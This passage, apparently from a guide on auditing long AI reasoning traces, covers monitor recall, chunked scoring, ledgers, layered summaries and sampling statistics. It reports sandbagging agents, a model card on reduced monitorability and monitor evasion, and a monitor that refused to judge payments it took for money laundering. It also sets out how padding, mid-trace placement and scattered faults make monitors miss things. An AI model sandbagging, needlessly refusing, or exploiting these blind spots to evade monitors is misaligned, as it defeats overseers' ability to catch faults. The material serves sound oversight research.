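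DeltaBench can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but an experiment from May 2026 comes much closer. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, records of coding agents that contained a dangerous action. They then gave the same monitors the same records with 800,000 tokens of harmless activity added in front. The monitors missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often in the longer versions. Such an increase matters more if the monitor was reliable to begin with, for example if its miss rate rises from 1% to 30%, than if it already missed 20% and now misses 40%.

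The lengths are realistic because coding agents' records often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier tests of monitors rarely went above 100,000. The researchers adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean records. They did not measure the false alarm rate precisely, so comparing one monitor's results across lengths is more reliable than comparing different monitors.

Recall also depended on position, and was lowest when the dangerous action came in the middle of the record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the record and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost far less recall. More reasoning usually helped the other monitors too, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it in the test with 800,000 tokens before the record.

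The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Reminders.** They inserted a note after each of the agent's tool calls telling the monitor to look for dangerous actions. This helped with obvious ones but not with subtler ones that had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side.
- **Repeated monitoring.** They ran the monitor at several points while the record was still growing, so that it had a chance to see each action when it was recent. More frequent checks caught more.
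- **Extra training.** They trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of up to 65,000 tokens. It improved a lot on a test that closely resembled its training material, but showed no statistically significant gain on the other.

Repeated monitoring is the most promising of these for an overseer, but each check rereads the trace from the start. Ten evenly spaced checks of the transit trace would read 6,000 tokens, then 12,000, and so on up to 60,000, for a total of 330,000. At the assumed price, that input would cost 66 cents instead of 12. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of sound traces, independently of the others, ten checks would together flag 18% of them. In practice, the false alarms would overlap more because the checks read much of the same text, but the overseer should still set the flagging threshold by the false alarm rate of the whole series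 rather than of a single check.

The experiment covered only actions within a short stretch of the record, and faults spread over many steps may be harder to catch. The transit trace, at 60,000 tokens, is also far shorter than the padded records, so the overseer can't use these figures to estimate recall on that trace.

Not every monitor becomes less accurate as sessions get longer. In *The Oversight Gap*, published in September 2026, Xu studied faults that show up only when a monitor compares two runs, such as one customer's private data affecting the reply to another. Xu gave each of seven monitors two runs and a rule for comparing them. Average accuracy fell smoothly as the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, but the average didn't represent any single monitor. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or gained up to 9.

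Their results on short sessions did not predict which two would fail, so an overseer has to test the particular monitor on records as long as those it will read. Xu's monitors showed no such decline when they saw only one run, but only because that run contained no evidence of the fault, so they were guessing at every length.

### Why both results can be true

Longer reasoning about a task can put more evidence into the trace, while more text on other matters makes the same evidence harder to find. Xu's paper contains a bound that helps to keep these apart. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from sound runs and P₁ the distribution of traces from faulty ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of traces. It is 0 if sound and faulty runs produce identical traces and 1 if their traces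 never overlap. For any monitor that reads one trace,

½ × (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

The left-hand side is called balanced accuracy. A monitor in effect chooses a set of traces to approve, and its balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the probability that a sound trace falls in that set and the probability that a faulty one does. The bound follows because TV is defined as the largest such difference over all sets.

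Adding harmless text to every record doesn't change TV if the text is chosen without regard to whether the record is faulty, because an ideal monitor could ignore it. So when real monitors miss more faults after 800,000 harmless tokens, the evidence is still there and they are failing to use it. But if a model reasons for longer about the doubtful step itself, TV can rise, and the best possible monitor then gets better.

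A real monitor's accuracy depends on both effects. Suppose a short trace has a TV of 0.4, which caps balanced accuracy at 70%, and the monitor achieves nine tenths of the possible gain over guessing, so it scores 68%. A longer trace has a TV of 0.9, which raises the cap to 95%. The monitor does better with the longer trace if it achieves six tenths of the possible gain (77%), but worse if it achieves only three tenths (about 64%). These numbers are invented, but they show why a finding that length helps in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

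In the transit trace, a passage that works out how many buses the city must buy in each decade would help a monitor detect that one fleet isn't enough. Another 20,000 tokens on tram noise would only put more text between the bus figure and the total that uses it.

The two sets of tests also give the monitor different tasks. Most of Guan and colleagues' tests concern the model's conduct or what influenced it, which the model may mention explicitly, and extra reasoning gives it more chances to do so. In DeltaBench, the monitor has to find errors that the model hasn't noticed, which means redoing the work. A longer trace may therefore not make it easier for the monitor to check whether the transit answer is correct.

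Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) partly test this explanation in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics three times, changing only the maximum response length. They then used the same score as Guan and colleagues to measure how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints on the model's answers.

| Limit during training | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions | General questions | Average |
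|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model trained with the longest limit performed slightly better on its tasks, but its traces were harder to monitor. By the end, the average monitoring score was not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a generous limit encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, while a tight one pushes the model to write what matters. If so, the result fits the account above, because the extra text would dilute the evidence without adding to it.

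But the experiment doesn't establish this. A lower score could mean that the monitor overlooked the evidence or that the model had stopped writing it down, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. Xiong and colleagues also point out that they varied the limit during training, whereas Guan and colleagues varied how long a finished model reasons. The two results are compatible because a training limit can change a model's learned behavior, while a later effort setting doesn't. The test covered one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one kind of data.

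In other tests, Xiong and colleagues found lower scores on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on hard science questions than on easier ones. Harder tasks usually need longer traces, so an overseer who moves on to longer tasks may lose recall because the tasks are harder, even if length itself does not reduce it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the card, Astra scores significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths when the monitor sees the full record. The card describes the decrease as a drop in how much incriminating information the trace contains. In the terms used above, TV has fallen, and a monitor cannot recover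 the missing information by reading more carefully.

The comparison at matched lengths matters because Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning generally went with higher scores. A trace from Astra can be as long as one from Sol and still give the monitor less information. Guan and colleagues had also examined two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found no lasting decline in monitorability as training went on. They warned that two runs were not enough to predict what would happen at larger scales.

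OpenAI also concluded, largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, that models of Astra's class could do so under adversarial conditions. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which it took to mean that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

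If misconduct is rarer, a monitor with the same recall will miss fewer faulty traces, but a drop in recall can outweigh that gain. In the example of 1,000 transit traces, if a new model halves the number of faulty traces from 20 to 10 but recall falls from 90% to 70%, the monitor would miss three faulty traces instead of two. An overseer who switches from Sol to Astra therefore needs to measure recall again before relying on the old threshold, even if the monitor and trace length stay the same.

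## Cutting a finished trace into pieces

An overseer can cut a finished trace into pieces and have the monitor judge them one at a time, but can't turn the trace into a tree. The monitor then reads less text for each judgement, and a flag points to a particular place in the trace. The simplest version scores every piece separately and keeps the highest score. Other versions first condense the trace into a list of facts or layers of summaries.

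### Scoring chunks separately

The overseer cuts the trace at regular intervals, such as every 5,000 tokens or every 20 messages of an agent's run. The monitor gets each chunk on its own, with the same instructions, and scores it from 0 to 100. The overseer then compares the highest score with a threshold.

Taking the average instead would hide most faults. If one chunk of 15 scores 90 and the rest score 5, the average is about 11. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing agents' transcripts, splits any transcript too long for the monitor into segments that fill up to 80% of the monitor's available context. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a page of the tool's documentation, the tool counts a "yes" on any segment as a "yes" for the whole transcript, but it averages numerical scores unless the user chooses another rule. A monitor with a million-token window would get the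 whole transit trace as one segment unless the user set a smaller size.

A small experiment in 2026 suggests that cutting can help even when the transcript fits easily in the monitor's context window. It used 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset that METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built to measure how reliable its monitors are. The agent behaved normally in 293 transcripts and showed some form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance or behaviour that resembles it) in the other 260. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, with a threshold of 50.

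| What the agent did | What chunking added |
|---|---|
| Left the problem partly unsolved, to help the user learn | Caught about 93% of the whole-transcript monitor's misses |
| Imitated a weaker model | Caught about 86% of the misses |
| Refused the task | Caught about 45% of the misses |
| Sabotaged the task | Marginal gain |
| Reasoned about aspects of the task that it didn't need | Nothing: both methods missed all 53 cases |
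| Gave up with resources left | Nothing: both methods missed all 17 cases |

The percentages are shares of the misses, not recall. For example, the whole-transcript monitor caught roughly half of the refusals on transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, so recovering 45% of the rest would raise recall to a little over 70%.

GPT-4.1 mini can retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a million tokens, so these transcripts were well within its limits. The experimenters suspect that the evidence sits in a short stretch of the transcript and that the surrounding text dilutes it, but they did not measure this. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that monitors miss dangerous actions more often when harmless text comes first. It also fits the finding that the models He and colleagues tested, which score a trace section by section, were steadier as traces grew.

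For the agents that gave up, the missing evidence may be outside the transcript. In one of METR's examples, an agent reports that it has tried everything and keeps running out of time. METR knew that the agent had used only 50.2% of its tokens and that people and other models had completed the task. A monitor that doesn't know those two facts has little reason to doubt the agent, whether it reads the transcript whole or in pieces.

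The experiment was a 30-hour project that tested one chunk size, one threshold and one small monitor. Nearly all the bad behaviour came from agents METR had instructed to misbehave, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a 5% false alarm rate, so a stronger monitor may leave fewer missed runs for chunking to catch.

### Tokens and false alarms

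A cut can fall in the middle of an argument, so overseers often let neighbouring chunks overlap. If each chunk has c tokens and shares a fraction o of them with the next, a new chunk starts every c(1 − o) tokens. A trace of L tokens then needs about L ÷ c(1 − o) chunks, and the monitor reads

c × L ÷ c(1 − o) = L ÷ (1 − o) tokens.

If consecutive chunks overlap by 20%, checking the whole 60,000-token transit trace means reading 60,000 ÷ 0.8 = 75,000 tokens. If the chunks are 5,000 tokens long, there are 15 of them, and any passage of up to 1,000 tokens appears whole in at least one.

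Every chunk also needs its own copy of the brief and instructions. At 2,000 tokens each, the 15 copies add 30,000 tokens and bring the total to 105,000. Reading those tokens costs 21 cents at the prices assumed earlier, and writing a 500-token report on each chunk adds about 8 cents. The whole audit costs 29 cents, compared with 15 cents for a single pass.

Smaller chunks increase this overhead. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They modelled a check of n actions as using F + n × i tokens, and measured a fixed overhead F of about 655 tokens and an additional i of about 135 tokens per action. Checking one action at a time therefore takes about 790 tokens per action, while checking eight together takes about 217.

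A monitor that sees one chunk knows nothing about the text before it. The repeated monitoring described earlier avoids this, and also lets the overseer stop an agent partway through. If it rereads the trace from the start at each of k evenly spaced checkpoints, the monitor reads

L/k + 2L/k + … + L = L(k + 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

For the transit trace with 60 checkpoints, that is 60,000 × 61 ÷ 2 = 1.83 million tokens, about 24 times the 75,000 tokens for overlapping chunks. Those 1.83 million tokens cost $3.66 before instructions and reports.

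False alarms accumulate over chunks as they do over repeated checks. If the monitor wrongly flags a fraction f of sound chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a sound trace of n chunks with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarm rate per chunk | Whole trace, 15 chunks | Whole trace, 60 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% |

In the example of 1,000 transit traces, 980 of which are sound, a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk produces about 137 false alarms. A monitor with a 1% rate on whole traces produces about 10. To match that, the overseer would have to cut the rate per chunk to about one in 1,500, which usually means a higher threshold and lower recall.

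The formula overstates the problem when the mistakes overlap. Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review sound plans five times each, showing it a different number of actions each time. It rejected between 31% and 70.5% of the plans, depending on how many actions it saw. If the five verdicts had been independent, 99% of the plans would have received at least one rejection, but only 78% did. However, all five reviews of a plan included the same final action. Chunks of a trace share much less text, so their false alarms will probably overlap less.

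In the 30-hour project, the chunked monitor raised no false alarms on 293 normal transcripts. That is encouraging, but if the true false-alarm rate were 0.5% per transcript, the same result would occur about 23% of the time.

False alarms also take less time to investigate when the flag points to a chunk. A person can read a 5,000-token chunk in about 16 minutes, compared with 3.2 hours for the whole trace, although some flags will require reading other chunks too.

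### Extracting a ledger

The facts that reveal the missing bus fleet may be in different chunks. A ledger collects them in one place. One model reads the whole trace and lists the relevant facts, and a second model judges the list without seeing the trace. For the transit question, each entry could give a cost, its latest value, the years it covers and where it appears in the trace. An entry of $60 million for buses that covers only 15 years would stand out in a 30-year comparison.

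Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested this on an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They added irrelevant searches to stretch some records beyond 50,000 tokens, and put one of four kinds of fault into the bad runs:

- The agent paid an email address that differed from the right one by a letter.
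- It paid Olivia when a file named Jake as the person in the role.
- It split a prohibited $9,500 transfer into three payments of $3,100.
- It spent from the dining budget when the user had allowed only the resort budget.

Each bad run had a good counterpart without the fault. Seven Claude models monitored the runs and scored them for suspicion from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average score for good runs from the average for bad ones, giving a gap of at most 4. When the monitor read the whole record with a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour, the gap fell to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Good runs sometimes scored higher than bad ones. With a ledger, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 on most kinds of fault. All seven models improved on the budget restriction, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex tests.

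The ledger also reduced refusals. When Haiku 4.5 had to judge the split payments directly, it refused for every record under 40,000 tokens and for at least 80% of longer ones, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering. A neutral request to list repeated payments avoided these refusals. But the list sometimes left out what made the payments suspicious, so the second model gave them low scores. For example, three payments of $3,100 look ordinary to a model that doesn't know about the prohibited transfer.

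It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from separating extraction from judgement. For the other three kinds of fault, the extraction prompt told the first model which rule to check and asked for a pass or fail verdict, which the second model then saw. The ordinary monitor got no such help. A more specific instruction alone made Xu's monitors much more accurate, so a fairer comparison would give the same specific question to a monitor that reads the whole record in one pass.

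The method still requires the first model to read everything, and it can overlook a fact just as an ordinary monitor can. If F is the length of the instructions to each model, E the length of the ledger and R the length of the final report, the models together

read L + 2F + E tokens and write E + R tokens.

For the transit trace, with 2,000 tokens of instructions per model, a 4,000-token ledger and a 1,000-token report, the models read 68,000 tokens and write 5,000, which costs about 19 cents. A person could also read the ledger in place of the second model, in about 13 minutes, and that might be the best use of this method when the decision is important. But whoever judges the ledger depends on its headings. If it has no entry for the years each cost covers, they won't see that the fleet is missing.

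### Summarising in layers

A ledger works best when the overseer knows which facts to ask for. Summaries are less specific, so they can include things the overseer didn't anticipate. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic used summaries to watch for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, and the model uses them to write a report on the overall pattern, usually across a single user's interactions. The report cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the report. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and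 a random sample of others.

The second layer can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference appears only across many requests. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed that kind of harm.

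Anthropic's staff compared the first-layer summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The more summaries an audit depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is incomplete. If the transit trace is cut into 12 chunks and each summary independently has a 98% chance of being complete enough, the chance that all 12 are is 0.98¹², or about 78%. The rate for chunks could also be lower than 98%, because Anthropic summarised whole interactions, not stretches of a longer text.

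If each layer shrinks the text to a fraction r of its length, the summariser reads about

L(1 + r + r² + …) = L ÷ (1 − r) tokens.

With r at one tenth, this is about 67,000 tokens for the transit trace. Twelve chunk summaries and one overall summary, with 2,000 tokens of instructions for each, would cost about 25 cents. The overseer could read the 600-token overall summary in two minutes and follow any link back to a 5,000-token chunk.

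For much longer records, some layering of this kind is almost unavoidable. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute and applies it to a 13-million-token run in which an agent and its sub-agents wrote a machine learning paper. A person would need about 680 hours to read that much text once. The tool divides a run into phases, labels and briefly describes each one, and places them on a timeline with token use and other recorded events. A reviewer can open a phase and go from its description to the original text.

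In the example run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by research activity, and gave the same label all five times for 82% of them. Only two outputs ended up with the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have rarely hypothesised, or the labeller may have missed cases because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Agreement between repeated labels doesn't rule out missed cases, since the model can make the same mistake five times.

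Summaries have the same weakness. A reviewer can follow a link to check a statement in the report against the source, but has no link to anything the report left out. By default, the tool's built-in phase labeller receives at most a 300-character excerpt of each message, so it can miss a fault in the rest. Reading a random sample of the original text, as Anthropic's reviewers did, gives some protection. But Anthropic drew its sample only after a report had raised suspicion, so this check would not reveal faults missing from a report that looked harmless. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure how much reviewing time their tool saves or how many problems reviewers miss when using it.

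### Why a chunk is not a node

In a strictly isolated tree, a node's checker has all the information the model had when it wrote the node. A chunk's checker may lack some of that information, because any sentence in the chunk may depend on any earlier part of the trace.

The short tram and busway trace shows what can go wrong. A monitor that sees only step 3 finds that 60 buses at $1 million each cost $60 million, which looks correct without the information that the comparison covers 30 years. A monitor that sees only steps 5 to 8 finds no arithmetic error. One that sees only step 2 correctly reports that 4 × 30 is not 140, but it has no access to step 5, which fixes the mistake. Under the highest-score rule, that harmless slip can get the whole trace flagged.

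Putting the city's brief in front of every chunk would supply the 30-year period, and a running list could keep track of the figures still in use. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they included earlier summaries from the same level with each part of a novel. But the overseer would have to trust whoever chose the extra context, and people were barely better than chance at identifying which earlier sentence had influenced a later one.

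Missing information can also make a monitor reject sound work. In one set of tests by Han and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B reviewed up to eight planned actions without seeing the results of any before the last. It rejected 42% of sound plans with one action and 94% of those with eight, even though it had been told that a missing result was no evidence of an error. Supplying the missing results lowered the eight-action rate to 29%. Adding meaningless padding instead gave a rate of 97%, so the drop came from the information and not the added length.

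That set had only 31 sound plans, and in a second set with 200, the missing results explained less of the increase. Still, a chunk from the middle of a trace often uses results that its monitor isn't shown. Argument trees can have similar gaps when a node omits something its checker needs, but the system can at least be required to write each node so that it stands alone.

Some faults are spread across several passages. The three payments of $3,100 could fall in three different chunks, where each would look ordinary on its own. Overlapping the chunks by 20% helps only if the payments are close together. In the transit trace, the maintenance estimate appears at token 9,000, changes at 31,000 and enters the conclusion at 58,000. A chunk would need to be about 49,000 tokens long to contain all three passages, and at that length there is little point in cutting the trace.

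The mayor's preference could have an even less visible effect. Suppose the model makes 12 estimates of busway costs, each in a different chunk, and every one falls in the lowest quarter of its plausible range. An unbiased estimate would fall there a quarter of the time, so a monitor has no reason to give any single chunk a high score. But if the estimates were unbiased and independent, the chance of all 12 falling there would be (1/4)¹², or about one in 17 million. A ledger that recorded where each figure fell in its range would reveal the bias, but the overseer would have to think to ask for that information.

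## How much a random sample of subtasks can show

The nodes of a tree transcript are already separate, so an overseer can check a random sample and use the results to judge the rest. Company auditors and election officials have long used this kind of sampling, and their statistical methods apply to nodes with little change. A sample of about 60 nodes can show that a system doesn't make faults at a high rate.

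### How many nodes to check

Suppose a fraction p of all nodes is faulty, and the overseer always recognises a faulty node. One random check misses the faults with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). With p at 5%, that means 59 checks, or about an hour and a half of reading at the earlier rate of a minute and a half per node. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the tree. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, compares this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains, where a handful will probably contain one whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

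When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the formula shortens to n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. If n random checks find no faults, the overseer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 3/n, which is about 5% for 59 checks and 1% for 300. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 5% or more, 59 checks would all find no faults less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the overseer knew beforehand.

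In practice the overseer won't check the same node twice, and this makes each check slightly more informative. If b of the N nodes are faulty, the chance that n different nodes include at least one of them is

1 − C(N − b, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n nodes from N. The correction is usually small. In *Planning*, a guide to sampling software for auditors, a 3% fault rate among 1,000 items takes 94 checks, compared with 99 by the simpler formula. It matters more in a small tree with few faults, such as the 156-node transit tree:

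| Faulty nodes among 156 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | 0.7 hours |
| 8 | 48 | 1.3 hours |
| 4 | 82 | 2.2 hours |
| 2 | 121 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 | 149 | 3.9 hours |

If only one node is faulty, the formula reduces to n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the tree, however large it is. One more level of five-way splits would bring the total to 781 nodes, and the same chance of finding a single faulty one would take 742 checks. If 5% of the nodes were faulty, a 95% chance of finding at least one would still take no more than 59 checks.

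Elections are easier to audit because a little fraud rarely changes the result. Rivest takes a county with 400 precincts and a winning margin of 1%, and assumes nobody would dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Reversing the result would then mean corrupting at least 10 precincts, and a random check of 103 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The audit may well miss fraud in two or three precincts, but that much fraud couldn't have changed the winner. A weakest-link task is like an election that a single precinct can decide. Rivest says an auditor who wanted to detect any fraud at all would have to test everything in the worst case.

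### Why a clean sample doesn't vouch for one answer

If each node has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that all 156 are sound is

0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21.

A system that gets 99% of its nodes right still leaves a fault in about four out of five 156-node trees. If an overseer checks 59 nodes of one tree and finds them all sound, the chance that the whole tree is sound rises only to 38%, because 97 nodes remain unchecked. The overseer also doesn't know that the error rate is 1%. The clean sample by itself only makes error rates above 5% implausible, and at 5% only about one tree in 3,000 would be free of faults.

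A whole tree has a 95% chance of being sound if the system's fault rate is about 0.033% per node. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take some 9,100 clean checks spread over many trees, or about 240 hours of reading. Reading every node of one tree takes 4.1 hours. For a single important answer, then, reading everything takes less time than collecting enough samples to make a full reading unnecessary. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator that oversees company auditors, likewise says that if the cost of checking everything and the harm from a wrong conclusion don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

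The 21% figure depends on faults being independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), an unreviewed preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives limits that hold without this assumption. If every step has to be right, the system's reliability is at most that of its least reliable step and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates. For 156 nodes, each with a 1% error rate, the upper limit is 99%. The lower limit is uninformative because the error rates add up to 156%, which makes it negative. The system would reach 99% only if all its faults fell in the same 1% of trees. Real faults probably cluster in difficult tasks to some extent, so the share of sound trees may be well above 21%. An overseer can measure that share only by checking some trees completely.

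Sampling nodes can't reveal a question that is missing from the tree. If the transit tree has no node about replacing the buses after 15 years, all 156 nodes could be sound and the busway's estimated cost would still be $60 million too low. The PCAOB's standard warns that auditors likewise can't find items omitted from the accounts by sampling the recorded ones. It recommends sampling from a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales. For the transit question, an overseer could pick random items from the list of costs for a finished busway elsewhere and look for each one in the tree.

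### Estimating and training

Sampling is better for judging a system than for judging a single answer. If an overseer finds 60 faults among 3,000 nodes from 100 trees, the estimated fault rate is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.5% to 2.5% if the faults are independent. That is precise enough to compare two versions of the system, or to tell a company to expect only about 4% of such trees to be free of faults. The estimate applies only to the kind of task the trees came from.

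An overseer can also use random checks to train a system. If the overseer checks one node in ten and subtracts ten points for each fault found, a faulty node lowers the model's score by one point on average, the same as if the overseer checked every node and subtracted one point per fault. The signal is noisier, but training averages over many nodes. Human judgements of single nodes were enough to train OpenAI's book summariser.

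Training can also tolerate mistakes by the overseer. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that if an overseer gives the wrong reward 1% of the time, the expected reward changes by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model trained by reinforcement learning should still avoid highly undesirable actions. A 1% fault rate per node, however, spoils most answers to a weakest-link task with 156 nodes.

### Checkers that make mistakes

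Checking more nodes doesn't help with a fault that the checker can't recognise. In its standard, the PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, as distinct from sampling risk, which is the risk that a sample is unrepresentative. It notes that an auditor who doesn't recognise misstatements would miss them even after examining every item.

If the checker has recall r, a random check finds a fault with probability rp, so rp replaces p in the formula:

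1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ.

With p at 5% and a recall of 50%, the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119. Veterinary surveys routinely allow for tests that miss some cases. *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity* describes a farm with 6,000 pigs, where researchers wanted to rule out an infection rate of 2.5% using a test that detects 75% of infected animals. They took 162 samples, close to the 159 given by the formula above.

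If only one of the 156 nodes is faulty, the chance of finding it is r × n/N. At a recall of 50%, checking every node gives only a 50% chance of finding the fault. Checking every node five times, 780 checks in all, would raise that to 97% if the checks were independent, but a person who overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again.

If the checker also raises false alarms, the overseer can no longer treat any flag as proof of a fault. A checker that wrongly flags a fraction f of sound nodes produces n(1 − p)f false alarms on average in n checks. Suppose recall is 80%, f is 5% and the overseer wants to detect a 5% fault rate. The formula gives 74 checks, which would produce about three correct flags and three or four false ones. A sample of the same size from a perfectly sound tree would also contain three or four flags.

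The overseer can handle this by counting flags and accepting the work if there are few enough. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes such a cut-off for animal diseases. But the sample must then be large enough to distinguish between a flag rate of 5%, which comes from false alarms alone, and one of 8.75%, which includes real faults. Keeping the chance of error to 5% in each direction takes about 480 checks, or nearly 13 hours of reading. Investigating every flag takes much less time. The six or seven flags from 74 checks take a little over two hours to investigate at 20 minutes each, on top of two hours of reading. The 74 checks are enough only if the investigation reliably separates real faults from false alarms.

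### Faults that come in groups

Nodes with the same parent often have the same weakness. If the parent asks for costs "over the life of the vehicles" instead of over 30 years, all five answers below it may cover the wrong period. An overseer who has checked one of the five learns little more by checking the other four.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with cows from one herd, and measure it with the intracluster correlation ρ. This is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if belonging to the same group tells you nothing and 1 if all members of a group are alike. For checks made in groups of m, Stevenson gives the number by which to multiply the sample size, known as the design effect:

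D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A sample of n subtasks is then equivalent to n/D independent checks. With groups of five siblings and a ρ of 0.5, D is 3, so 59 checks are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. If 5% of subtasks are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault falls from 95% to roughly 64%. In Stevenson's example, a survey asks all 75 households in each village whether they still use a donated stove. With a ρ of 0.2, the answers from a whole village give less information than answers from five independent households.

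A ρ of 0.5 would be high for an animal disease. Stevenson gives typical values of 0 to 0.05 for diseases that don't spread between animals, and says values above 0.4 are uncommon. Those figures may be a poor guide to nodes, because a misleading question affects everything below it. An overseer would have to estimate ρ from earlier audits of similar trees.

The correlation doesn't matter if the overseer draws individual nodes at random from the whole tree and only wants to know about that tree. The table of 156 nodes holds however the faults are grouped. Drawing whole groups of siblings takes less reading, because siblings share context. If each node is 500 tokens long and checking it also requires reading its parent, five scattered nodes take 5,000 tokens of reading and five siblings take 3,000. With these numbers, the saving outweighs the loss of information only if ρ is below about 0.17.

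Grouping also makes estimates of a system's general quality less precise. In the sample of 3,000 nodes, the overseer took 30 nodes from each of 100 trees. If ρ within a tree is only 0.05, the design effect is 2.45. The sample then gives about as much information as 1,200 independent nodes, and the 95% range widens to 1.2% to 2.8%. Taking three nodes from each of 1,000 trees would raise that to about 2,700 independent nodes for the same number of checks. If the system has already produced the trees, spreading the checks this way adds little work.

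### Choosing nodes by risk

A simple random sample gives every node the same chance of selection, including those that are almost certainly right or that hardly affect the answer. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should instead examine individually any item that could by itself contain more than the tolerable error, and sample from the rest. They may be able to use a smaller sample if they group similar items and draw some from each group.

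In the short comparison of the tram and the busway, the busway came out $20 million cheaper. Under this rule, an overseer would check every figure that could plausibly be wrong by more than $20 million, including the $60 million for buses, before sampling any small costs.

Suppose earlier audits have shown fault rates of 0.1% for the transit tree's 125 bottom nodes and 3% for the 31 composition nodes above them. The chance that the whole tree is sound is then

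0.999¹²⁵ × 0.97³¹ ≈ 0.34.

Checking all 31 composition nodes takes about 50 minutes of reading. If the overseer finds and fixes every fault in them, the chance rises to 88%. Checking 31 nodes drawn at random from the whole tree takes the same time and raises the chance only to about 42%.

These gains depend on the two rates being roughly right. If the bottom nodes have become less reliable since the last audit, an overseer who checks only composition nodes will never find out, so every node should keep some chance of selection. An estimate of the overall fault rate must also correct for the unequal chances, or the riskiest nodes will count too heavily. If each draw selects node i with probability qᵢ, the overseer counts a fault found there as 1 ÷ (N × qᵢ) instead of 1, then divides the total by the number of draws.

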